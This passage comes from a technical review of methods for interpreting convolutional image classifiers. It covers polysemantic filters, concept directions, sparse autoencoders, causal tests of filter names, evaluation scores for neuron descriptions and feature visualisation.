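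The method then splits the filter. A filter's output is a sum of contributions from the previous layer, so it can be written as $c_1 + c_2 + c_0$. Here $c_1$ comes from earlier filters that matter mainly for the first concept, $c_2$ from those that matter mainly for the second, and $c_0$ from the rest. Hesse and colleagues replace the filter with three new ones, which output $c_1 + c_0$, $c_2 + c_0$ and $c_0$. Adding the first two and subtracting the third restores the original value:

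$$(c_1 + c_0) + (c_2 + c_0) - c_0 = c_1 + c_2 + c_0$$

If no ReLU comes before this addition, every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the network's predictions do not change.

Hesse and colleagues tested the split on new images for every polysemantic filter they found in the layer. On average, the filter for the correct concept had 114% or 125% of the original activation, depending on the class, while the filter for the other concept had a slightly negative activation. The third filter's activation was close to zero. The separation is not perfect, since an image generated for the clock filter still contains faint traces of cauliflower.

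These tests measured activations, not effects on predictions. But the split would also let a researcher ablate more precisely, by zeroing the clock filter while leaving most of the cauliflower response intact.

The method compares classes, so it finds only polysemantic filters whose concepts belong to different classes. It would miss a filter that responds to cat faces and cat legs if both belong to the same class. It could also split a single concept that takes two forms, such as clocks with hands and clocks with digits, if different earlier filters detect the two forms. Hesse and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and have so far split filters into only two concepts at a time.

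### One concept, many filters

The Broden images have labels for 1,197 concepts, far more than the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue from this kind of mismatch that if a network needs to represent more concepts than it has filters, at least some concepts must correspond to combinations of filters. The argument depends on how many concepts the network needs, which may be far fewer than people can list, and it doesn't establish how many filters a typical concept involves.

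Fong and Vedaldi therefore measured this. For each concept, they trained a set of weights, one per filter, to mark the concept's area in a photograph. If $A_k$ is the activation of filter *k* at some position and $T_k$ is the filter's threshold from the first version of network dissection, the prediction for that position is

$$M = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,[A_k > T_k]\Big)$$

The square brackets equal 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise, and *σ* maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The network stays unchanged. In a second task, Fong and Vedaldi used a weighted sum of the filters' average activations to predict whether the concept was anywhere in the picture. They compared both results with those of the best single filter, on images not used to train the weights.

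In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts when marking areas and for 88.1% when recognising whole pictures. For some colours, it did up to four times as well. The gains were larger in networks trained without class labels, which suggests these networks spread concepts over more filters.

The best number of filters depended on the task and the kind of concept. Performance at marking areas peaked at 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Recognising whole pictures took about 50 filters for most kinds of concept, but only about 15 for scenes.

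A combination of filters has an built-in advantage over a single filter, because a single filter is a combination in which all other weights are zero. With enough training images, a combination should never do much worse. Most of the failures are consistent with this explanation, since 103 of the 133 concepts for which the combination lost on whole pictures had at most 20 training images that showed the concept. The size of the gains and the number of filters needed are therefore better evidence than the share of concepts for which the combination won.

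Even large gains show only that the layer contains information about the concept. Hayne and colleagues' experiments showed that a classifier may not use such information. Single filters match more concepts than random mixtures do, so they are not arbitrary. For about 80% of concepts in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, the filters that matched a concept best on their own also tended to get the largest weights.

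The best single filter for a concept also misses it in many ordinary photographs. For dogs and trains, the filter's active area often did not overlap the object, usually because the activation never exceeded the threshold. Such a filter would still get the name "dog" if all the images that activate it most strongly show dogs. Removing it might change few predictions, since other filters respond to dogs too.

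Filters also contribute to many concepts. Filter 66 in the same layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. "Torso of a farm animal" describes it well, while "sheep" would be a poor name, so a filter can contribute to several concepts without being polysemantic.

### Filters that signal an absence

A filter can also be more active when something is missing. Suppose it outputs ReLU(*s* − *t*), where *s* measures snow and *t* measures trees. It responds to snow without trees, so the images that activate it most all show open snow. A researcher would name it "snow", even though it can be inactive in a snowy forest. The absence of trees is part of the reason for the activation, but looking at the images doesn't reveal this because they also lack thousands of irrelevant things.

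In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a filter as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to a picture lowers the filter's activation. They trained a tiny network to decide whether a picture contains a green pixel. Its output for "no green" had a positive connection to a filter for red and blue pixels and a negative connection to a filter for green ones. The patches that activated this output most contained red or blue pixels, so they did not show that the output depended on green.

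To look for the same effect in ImageNet classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each filter in the last layer most and pasted a 48×48 patch into a corner. The table shows the average activation afterwards:

| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| From images that activate the filter most | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| From images that activate the filter least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

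Random patches removed about 10% of the activation, while the least activating patches removed 68% in VGG-19 and 83% in ResNet-50. The researchers had chosen these patches for their low activation, so some drop was expected. But each patch covers only about 5% of a standard 224×224 picture, so it must suppress the response to the rest of the picture.

An older method describes filters with logical expressions that can include "not", such as "water but not blue". Patches chosen by this method lowered the activation no more than random patches did. Here, "not" means only that the filter's active area does not overlap with the concept. A filter for snow is inactive on sofas, but adding a sofa to a ski slope would not necessarily suppress the filter.

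The absence of features seems to help distinguish similar classes. One ResNet-50 filter responds to features of Border Collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. A good description of the filter would have to mention both breeds. Finding the suppressing features requires looking at the images that activate the filter least, with activations measured before the ReLU, because after it a suppressed filter and one with nothing to respond to both output zero.

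This definition is broad. Most filters have some negative weights, so nearly all of them may encode the absence of something, though many of these effects could be too small to matter. Hesse and colleagues also show that an absence can affect predictions. They trained classifiers on pictures of skin lesions, with a colourful patch beside every benign lesion. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". But when the patches appeared beside malignant lesions, the network recognised only 17% of those lesions. It had apparently learned to treat a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Discouraging this as well raised the figure to 43%, but some of the effect remained.

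### Does the classifier use arms to recognise dumbbells?

Of the filters that Ghorbani and Zou found critical to "dumbbell", one responds to images of dumbbell-like shapes and another to images of people with visible arms. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that the second filter matters because arms and dumbbells often appear together in photographs.

This is plausible, but there are at least three possibilities. The filter may respond to arms, which the classifier uses as evidence for a dumbbell. It may respond to part of the dumbbell, such as the end of a bar, and arms may appear in the images only because people were holding the dumbbells. Or it may respond to both together, such as a hand closed around a bar.

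Ablation cannot distinguish these possibilities because it changes only the filter's output. The activation passed to the rest of the network carries no information about what caused it. If an arm, a bar or a hand around a bar produces the same activation, ablating the filter has the same effect.

The choice of photographs adds to the problem. Ghorbani and Zou measured accuracy on the class "dumbbell", so every photograph in the test showed a dumbbell. The test had no separate case of arms without dumbbells, which would help to tell the explanations apart. Edited images that show the arm and the dumbbell separately could settle the question, but even a complete list of filter effects for the original photographs would not.

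### Patterns without everyday names

Some filters respond to one consistent pattern that has no common name. Olah and colleagues describe a family of filters in InceptionV1, which they call high-low frequency detectors, that are active where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. Each filter responds to the pattern in a different orientation. These filters probably help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

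A person can describe such a filter in one sentence, even though a fixed list of objects and materials has no good label for it. These filters confused Olah and colleagues at first, but after studying InceptionV1 for thousands of hours, they believe that most of its filters, or combinations of filters, are understandable. Other researchers doubt this, and people who spend that long looking for meaning in filters may imagine it.

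### Learned directions instead of filters

If a concept corresponds to a combination of filters, researchers could study the combination directly. The activations of all filters at one position form a list of numbers, *x*, and a combination corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns a set of directions, usually called features, from many examples of *x*. It approximates each example as

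$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i$ is the strength of that feature at this position, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction, but allows only a few features to be active at once. There can be many more features than filters, so each concept in a superposition can in principle have its own.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained such autoencoders on five early layers. InceptionV1 has a well-known family of filters for curves in different orientations, but some orientations have no filter. The autoencoders found features for several of these missing orientations. They also split a filter for boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

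Another filter responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder mainly split it into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty on active features, the third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger. This suggests that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, but also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic test.

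Sparse autoencoders are harder to use on later layers because many of the learned features are almost never active. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reduced this problem by keeping exactly 32 features active at each position. The resulting features represented animals facing left or right, parts of animals and particular dog breeds, among other things. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the last stage of a ConvNeXt that recognises types of aircraft.

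Researchers can measure the effect of a feature in much the same way as that of a filter. To remove feature *i*, they subtract $f_i d_i$ from the activations at every position. If $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average strength and $w_c$ is the list of weights for class *c*, the effect in the pooled, linear design is

$$\Delta z_c = -\bar f_i\,(w_c \cdot d_i)$$

This intervention could remove a cat feature from a filter that also responds to cars without changing its response to cars. Researchers still need to measure the effect, because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, not to find what matters for predictions. Features also need names, as filters do, and the problem with arms and dumbbells remains.

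Sparse autoencoders add their own assumptions, including that each concept corresponds to a single direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) question this in *Structuring Sparsity*, using the same curves in InceptionV1. A curve's orientation varies continuously around a full circle, but an autoencoder that gives each feature one direction has to divide the circle into slices. The features that filled Gorton's gaps may therefore be extra slices of a continuous range, and their number may depend more on the autoencoder than on the network.

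Fel and colleagues let each feature use a block of several directions, and a single block covered all the orientations. Three regular patterns accounted for 89% of the variation within this block. One of these patterns stays the same when a curve is turned by 180°. A filter that responds to two opposite orientations could therefore be part of one orderly system, even though it looks polysemantic when studied alone.

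On artificial data, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in the original components, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But this test favoured blocks, because the data were sums of the kind of shapes they are designed to capture.

Another weakness of autoencoders is that they reconstruct a layer's activations incompletely, whereas filters describe them completely. The missing part could affect the prediction. Hesse and colleagues raise this objection in their paper on splitting filters, a method that leaves the network's computation intact. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, measured how much is missing in two language models. The larger of the published feature sets they tested reproduced only 71% to 77% of the variation in the activations. The features were easier to tell apart than single units, which Hu and colleagues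 consider necessary for each to have one clear meaning.

They also trained a new kind of autoencoder that did well on both measures. It reproduced 86% to 97% of the variation in language models and image generators, but they did not test it on image classifiers.

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a unique set of features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders can behave alike without learning the same features. Two researchers who study the same classifier start with the same filters but may end up with different features. An explanation based on learned features is therefore more convincing if those features reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start.

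## How can a proposed concept be tested?

The explanation "snow activates this filter, and the filter raises the 'ski resort' logit" contains two causal claims, and each needs its own intervention. A researcher can test the first by changing the photograph and measuring the filter's activation, and the second by changing the filter's output and measuring the logit. Ablation tests only the second claim. The evidence for the first is often just a person's impression of the photographs that activate the filter most, which is why the role of arms in recognising dumbbells remained unclear.

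An explanation can be misleading even if the concept activates the filter and the filter affects the classifier's output. Suppose that adding snow to a photograph raises a filter's activation from 3.0 to 3.2, and that ablating the filter lowers the "ski resort" logit by 1.6. Snow adds only 0.2 to the activation, so nearly all of the filter's effect comes from something else in the photograph. A researcher has to combine the two interventions to find out how much of the concept's effect passes through the filter.

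### Combining an edit with an ablation

Take an invented photograph of a ski resort and a copy without the snow. Run both through the classifier normally, then run both again with the filter ablated. The "ski resort" logits might be:

| | With snow | Without snow | Effect of snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter intact | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Filter ablated | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fall caused by ablation | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

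Snow adds 2.0 to the logit when the filter works and only 0.5 when it doesn't, so 1.5 of the effect depends on the filter. The other 0.5 reaches the logit by other routes. In general, if *z* is the logit, the part that depends on the filter is

$$D = (z_{\text{snow, intact}} - z_{\text{no snow, intact}}) - (z_{\text{snow, ablated}} - z_{\text{no snow, ablated}})$$

In the pooled, linear design, the replacement value is the same for both photographs and cancels. If *w* is the filter's weight and *F* its pooled activation, then

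$$D = w\,(F_{\text{snow}} - F_{\text{no snow}})$$

With a weight of 0.5 and pooled activations of 3.2 and 0.2, *D* is 1.5 whether the researcher replaces the activation with zero or with its mean. For filters in earlier layers, the replacement value can change the result a lot.

The test should measure effects in logits, because a concept's effect on the probability can change when a filter is ablated even if the filter is unrelated to the concept. Suppose the logit of "ski resort" exceeds that of the only other class by 4, with snow contributing 2 and an unrelated filter always contributing the other 2. Removing the snow lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.881 with the filter intact, and from 0.881 to 0.500 with the filter ablated. The second drop is almost four times as large, although the effect in logits is 2 both times.

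Even when measured in logits, *D* can be wrong for several reasons. For example, an edit that removes the snow may also darken the picture or delete the skiers, and the loss of the skiers might then explain the 1.5. A control edit that changes an area of the same size but leaves the snow in place would help rule this out.

Backup filters make *D* too small. Suppose that snow switches on both filters in the earlier OR network, where either one is enough for a full score. Ablating one leaves the effect of snow unchanged, so *D* is zero for each filter, although together they produce the whole effect.

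An unnatural replacement value can make *D* too large. Suppose a later filter outputs ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), where *a* is the tested filter's activation, which is 1 on every photograph, and *b* rises from 0 to 1 when there is snow. Snow then raises the output from 0 to 1. If a researcher sets *a* to 0, a value it never has, the output stays at 0 with or without snow, so *D* is 1 even though the tested filter does not respond to snow. Replacing *a* with its mean would give the correct *D* of 0. The researcher could also catch the mistake by recording the filter's activation on both photographs and seeing that it is the same.

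### Removing the concept from the photograph

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested some of the names LINE had produced. They instructed an image-editing model to remove the named object from a photograph, then compared the filter's activation before and after. The filters came from the last layer before classification in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the filter with that name almost to zero. Removing or altering a barometer also lowered the activation of the "barometer" filter.

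The editing model failed to remove the object from some photographs for one filter, and it changed unrelated things for another. In one of six photographs for the second filter, the activation rose after the edit. The edited picture also sometimes had a different resolution from the original, which could lower the activation by itself. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed this when they tried to edit more photographs, and they recommend checking the edits by eye. They chose filters that already had a strong association with their names, so the examples do not show how often LINE's names would pass this test.

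Blurring part of a photograph is simpler than having a model redraw it. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used blurring to find the region that a filter responds to. It first sorted the filters in the last layer by their contribution to the predicted class (weight times activation), then added these contributions one by one until that class had the highest score. The filters included by that point formed the explanation. In a ResNet-50, one filter was enough for the median photograph.

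Next, for each class, they set each filter's threshold at its lowest activation on the training photographs of that class whose explanations included the filter. They drew boxes around the brightest areas of the filter's heat map, blurred the image inside them, and checked whether the activation fell below the threshold. If it did not, they included weaker areas and tried again. The test measures only the filter's activation, so a region can pass even if blurring it leaves the prediction unchanged.

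For the ResNet-50, this search found a region in 116 of 129 cases, but blurring randomly placed rectangles of about the same size succeeded in 105. The successful regions were large, with a median of 46% of the picture for the guided search and 61% for the random one. Blurring half a photograph will disturb many filters, so a region that passes is only weak evidence for any particular pattern inside it. The results were more precise for a vision transformer, where the search succeeded in 274 of 276 cases with a median region of 24% of the picture.

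Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the blur itself can change an activation. The test also relies on a person to name the concept by deciding what many accepted regions have in common. One ResNet-50 filter responded to fox ears and the tops of churches, which are both triangular. "Triangle" is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require rounding off the ears without changing the fur.

### Generating the concept from scratch

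A researcher can also create new pictures of the concept and check whether they activate the filter. This tests whether the concept is enough to activate the filter beyond the pictures used to name it, whereas removing the concept from a particular photograph tests whether the filter needs it there.

Ji and colleagues built their select, hypothesise and verify method around such a test. After rejecting filters without a clear preference, they take the 20 photographs that activate a filter most and crop each one to its most active area. They sort the crops into groups, since a filter may respond to several things, and use CLIP to choose the two best-fitting names for each group from a fixed list. An image generator then draws each name many times. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the filter more strongly than 99% of real photographs do:

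$$\text{AR} = \frac{\text{generated pictures above the threshold}}{\text{all generated pictures}}$$

The test is designed so that a random real photograph passes 1% of the time. The name "small round beards" had a pass rate of 26%, so it described its filter poorly but was probably related to it.

The method's average rate of 86% for a ResNet-50 depends partly on the steps before this check. It falls to 82% if all 20 crops stay in one group, and to 78% if no filters are rejected at the start.

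Generated pictures also have to resemble the classifier's usual inputs. Ji and colleagues tried a ResNet-18 trained on satellite photographs, which differ greatly in perspective and texture from the generator's pictures. The average rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary scenes. For the older method CLIP-Dissect, the rates were 43% and 57%. A correct name can fail if, for example, the generator draws a river as seen from its bank but the filter responds to rivers seen from above.

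Ji and colleagues also tested how one ResNet-50 filter affects predictions. The filter responded mainly to cats' eyes, and ablating it lowered accuracy mostly on cat classes. These results support both claims, but they come from separate experiments. A filter that responded to the whole face could produce the same pattern of accuracy drops. Editing only the eyes, with the filter intact and then ablated, would show how much of the effect comes from the eyes.

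### Which scores can detect a bad description?

A more basic weakness of the activation rate is that it doesn't penalize concepts that are too narrow. If a filter responds to all cats, every picture of a black cat activates it, so "black cat" gets a perfect score. Human ratings often fail to penalize concepts that are too broad. Raters who see only the pictures that activate this filter most will agree that "animal" describes all of them.

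*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses these two errors to test the scores themselves. Both tests start with the correct concept for a filter and labels marking which pictures show it. The missing labels test deletes about half of the labels at random, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra labels test adds random labels until there are about twice as many, which imitates one that is too general. Either change makes the description worse, so a reliable score should fall. A score passes if it falls noticeably for more than 90% of filters in both tests, on real networks and on simulated filters that match a concept perfectly.

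The table shows how often some of the scores fell on real vision and language models:

| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of strongly activating pictures that show the concept | 98.7% | 0% |
| Share of pictures with the concept that strongly activate the filter | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Chance that a picture with the concept activates the filter more than one without it | 52.8% | 99.99% |
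| Difference in average activation with and without the concept | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy in predicting whether the filter is active | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five of the 18 tested scores passed: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall, the first two rows of the table) and the area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no fixed threshold.

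Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a filter is active only on the 10 pictures of cats in a collection of 10,000. If five of them lose their labels, the description "cat" is wrong about only five of the 10,000 pictures, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 99.95%. The third score in the table barely changes either, since the five pictures still labelled "cat" activate the filter more than almost all the others. IoU leaves out pictures that neither activate the filter nor show the concept, so it falls from 100% to 50%. In simulations with concepts that appear in more than a tenth of the pictures, every score except the first in the table could detect the extra labels.

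The third score is the AUC on which LINE did so well. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that it does not pass both tests, which is one reason they added the correlation with real photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that evaluations based on generated pictures have this bias in general. The generator supplies pictures known to show the concept, but nobody labels which of the other pictures also show it. A researcher therefore cannot tell whether a filter described as "black cat" also responds to many cats of other colors.

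The choice of pictures can make even a good score unreliable. Some studies calculate the correlation from a sample that is half strongly activating pictures and half random ones. With this sample, the correlation fell for only 60% of filters in the extra labels test.

A second experiment used units whose correct concept is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each unit stands for one class. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. IoU reached 0.81, and the share of strongly activating pictures that show the concept reached 0.67.

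They describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. These scores all measure how well a description predicts the filter's activation, not how the filter affects the classifier. In unedited pictures, a high correlation can also come from objects that usually appear together. For example, a filter that responds to cartons could be wrongly named after the cats sitting in them.

### Changing the concept and watching the prediction

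Other methods leave the filter out and measure the effect of the concept on the prediction directly, which corresponds to the first row of the ski resort table. The standard definition comes from *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019). If *f*(*I*) is the classifier's output for picture *I*, and *g* is the process that generates the pictures, the causal effect of concept *C* is

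$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

𝔼 means an average over pictures, and *do* means setting the concept to present or absent while leaving the rest of the process alone. For concepts with more than two values, such as the colour of a car, the paper compares a picture's own value with the average over the others.

Comparing ordinary photographs with and without the concept can give a result very different from the concept's causal effect. Suppose that skiers add 2 to the "ski resort" logit and snow adds 0.5. If 90% of snowy photographs show skiers but only 10% of the others do, the average logit is 2.1 higher on snowy photographs, even though adding snow without changing the skiers raises it by only 0.5.

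An average can also hide what happens in a single photograph. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, therefore edit one picture in many small steps. They ask an image-editing model to darken a dog's fur, for example, and increase the strength of the instruction from version to version. If *F*(*I*ₓ) is the output for version *x* and there are *n* versions, their score is the average size of the slope:

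$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \left|\nabla_x F(I_x)\right|$$

A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by about one percentage point per step.

The intermediate steps matter because an effect can reverse. Penzel and Denzler give the example of an age classifier and a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey to white. The probability of "young" might fall from 0.9 to 0.3 as the hair turns grey, then return to 0.9 when it is white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only the first and last pictures would show no effect. Using absolute values keeps the fall and rise from cancelling, but it also makes random fluctuations add up. To check for this, the researchers shuffle the outputs among the versions 10,000 times and compare the real score with the shuffled ones.

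One test of the method used three networks that classify cats and dogs. One was trained on normal pictures, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. As the fur of a light dog was darkened, both biased networks changed their predictions and the normal one did not. Yet the scores were similar, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the normal one, because the score measures how much the output changes, not whether the predicted class changes. The difference was clearer across all test pictures of dark cats, where the biased networks averaged 0.0047 and 0.0031 and the normal one 0.0015.

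Darkening the background also had a statistically significant effect on all three networks, although one of the scores was only 0.00006. Significance in this test is therefore a poor guide to whether an effect is large enough to matter.

Penzel and Denzler also used the score to predict whether an edit would change a network's answer. It was right in 84% and 82% of cases for the two biased networks, compared with 68% and 67% for the best of the older heat-map methods. The comparison gives their score an advantage because they calculate it from the network's outputs during the same edit, and large changes in those outputs tend to accompany a changed answer.

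The method also works with edits that need no image generator. For classifiers of skin lesions, the researchers blended colourful patches into pictures of melanomas. They had trained two versions of each network, a biased one that saw such patches on half of the harmless moles and another that saw them on none. The patches raised the score from 0.00061 to 0.00531 in a ResNet-18 and from 0.00001 to 0.00519 in a small ConvNeXt. On average, the biased ResNet-18 changed its answer from melanoma to harmless.

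In another test, they photographed toy animals on a turntable and gave the pictures to CLIP. The pictures matched the correct name best when the animal stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. This test didn't rely on an editing model, because the object itself was turned. But few concepts are as easy to change in front of a camera as an object's orientation.

All these tests require a researcher to suspect a concept in advance, and they don't show which filters produce the effect. A filter that responds to dark fur would be an obvious candidate in the biased networks, and ablating it during the same edit would show how much of the change depends on it.

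### Sets of concepts that keep or change an answer

A prediction may depend on several concepts at once, and editing them one at a time can miss this, just as ablating single filters can. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for two kinds of concept sets in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is sufficient to keep the prediction the same when the network loses all the others on a list. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction. A set is minimal if no concept can be left out of it.

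If A and B are concepts instead of filters, the earlier OR network has two sufficient sets, {A} and {B}, and one decisive set, {A, B}. The AND network has one sufficient set, {A, B}, and two decisive sets, {A} and {B}. Listing all the sufficient and decisive sets therefore distinguishes the two networks.

Every sufficient set must share at least one concept with every decisive set. If a sufficient set and a decisive set had no concept in common, removing the decisive set would leave the sufficient set complete, so the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. One of the paper's search methods uses this rule to propose new candidates from the sets it has already found.

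Canizales and colleagues remove concepts from the network's internal representation, not from the picture or from single filters. They pass short captions about a concept through CLIP's text encoder and average the results to get a direction for that concept. A linear formula, fitted on training pictures, translates the classifier's last activations into CLIP's representation and back. If *x* is the translated list of activations and *d* is the direction of a single concept, with length 1, the simplest way to erase the concept is

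$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

Given a list of concepts, their own method looks for a small change that sets the scores of the erased concepts to zero and keeps the other scores the same. They then translate the result back and run the final part of the classifier on it to get a prediction.

Proving that one concept out of 300 is sufficient would require testing every combination of the other 299. The paper avoids this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes the network's output from its original answer to a different one. Under that assumption, a single run with all the other concepts erased is enough. Canizales and colleagues report evidence for the assumption, but it can fail. For example, a network might classify a photograph of a car on a ferry as "car", and still do so with "road" and "water" erased, but switch to "ship" when only "water" is restored.

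They tested CLIP itself, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on photographs of animals and vehicles and on satellite pictures. "Harbour" alone was a sufficient set for some images of ships, as was "forest" for some images of deer. Such results could reveal that a classifier relies on backgrounds. However, erasing directions in this way preserves everything in the representation that no word on the list describes, so "forest" was sufficient only in combination with that undescribed content.

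For cars that ResNet-18 classified correctly, one combination of methods found an average of 548 sufficient sets and 1,602 decisive sets per photograph. Yet ten or fewer sets were usually enough to include at least one valid explanation for every photograph in a group. Some overlap is expected when each photograph has hundreds of explanations. When the researchers mixed groups with different classes or errors, each common set applied to a smaller share of photographs, which is better evidence that the common sets are informative. Sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to more photographs than larger sets.

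Some of the most widely applicable concept sets made little sense. For satellite pictures of farmland, they included "fairy" and "coal", each a complete explanation on its own. One explanation for ships consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts as signs that a network relies on spurious patterns, but the names could also be wrong. The direction that CLIP's text encoder gives for "fairy" may overlap with a colour or texture common in fields, and erasing that direction would remove the colour or texture too. Editing the suspected colour or texture in the satellite pictures would help to distinguish odd classifier behaviour from a misleading label.

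## How do filter effects compare with feature visualisation?

Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates a chosen filter, so it can suggest a concept that nobody had thought to test. The method uses only the part of the network before the filter, while ablating the filter tests the part after it. A filter can therefore have a striking visualisation but no effect on any prediction.

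### Generating an image from noise

Training adjusts a network's weights and leaves the pictures alone. Feature visualisation does the reverse. A program starts with random noise, runs it through the finished classifier, and uses backpropagation to compute how the filter's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. This is called gradient ascent. If $x_t$ is the image after *t* steps, $a_k$ is the average of filter *k*'s feature map and *η* is a small step size, then

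$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\, a_k(x_t)$$

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used this average as the target for most of its images of InceptionV1's filters. The target can also be the activation at a single position or a class's logit.

The earlier 2×2 filter for vertical edges responded to a bright bar. If the target is its activation at a single position, the gradient is the same as the filter's weights. Each step darkens the two pixels on the left and brightens the two on the right, until the patch contains a sharp edge. If the target is the average activation over a whole 4×4 image, the best image repeats the edge as often as it fits, so every row becomes 0 1 0 1. These stripes have a pooled activation of 4/3, twice that of the bar. The tiny network would give them a 99.8% probability of being a "post", compared with 95% for the bar.

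### Why the image needs restraints

In real classifiers, unrestrained gradient ascent mostly produces noise and fine, meaningless patterns that still activate the filter strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. They don't fully understand the cause, but pooling and convolutions with a stride above one seem to contribute, because both create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

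One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the activation. A common choice is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. For the edge filter, the scores of four images depend on the weight of this penalty:

| Each row of the image | Average activation | Total variation | Score with weight 0.1 | Score with weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes: 0 1 0 1 | 1.33 | 12 | 0.13 | −1.07 |
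| One edge: 0 0 1 1 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.27 | −0.13 |
| Bar: 0 1 1 0 | 0.67 | 8 | −0.13 | −0.93 |
| Blank: 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the stripes score highest. With a weight of 0.1, the highest score goes to the single edge, arguably the best picture of what the filter detects, and with a weight of 0.2 it goes to the blank image. The filter is the same in all three cases, so the visualisation depends on the weight the researcher chooses. *SALVE* (2025), which visualises features learned by an autoencoder, combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values. Blurring the image at each step works similarly, but like total variation, it also removes genuine edges.

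A second remedy is to transform the image at random before each step. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Patterns that still activate the filter after small movements therefore grow much more than patterns that activate it only in one exact position.

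The third remedy changes how the program represents the image. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The program can adjust these waves instead of pixels, scaling them so that the fine ones no longer dominate. The same images remain possible in theory, but the results look quite different in practice, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the new representation only speeds up the process or also favours certain images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) goes further with a method called MACO. It fixes the strength of each wave and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the waves line up. The image then cannot contain more fine detail than a typical photograph, and the method works on larger networks than earlier methods did.

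The strongest restraint is a generative network trained on photographs. It produces the most realistic images, but, as with the decoded activations discussed earlier, a convincing detail may come from the generator and not from the classifier.

### Diverse images and real photographs

A single image may show only one of the things that activate a filter. One InceptionV1 filter produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which looked like the top of a dog's head. To check, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once and rewarded them for being different. For each image, they computed a table *G* of how strongly every pair of filters in a layer is active in the same places:

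$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} A_{i,xy}\,A_{j,xy}$$

They then added a diversity term to the target. This term is the negative of the cosine similarity between the images' tables, summed over all pairs of images. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the filter seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs supported this, as one that activated the filter showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

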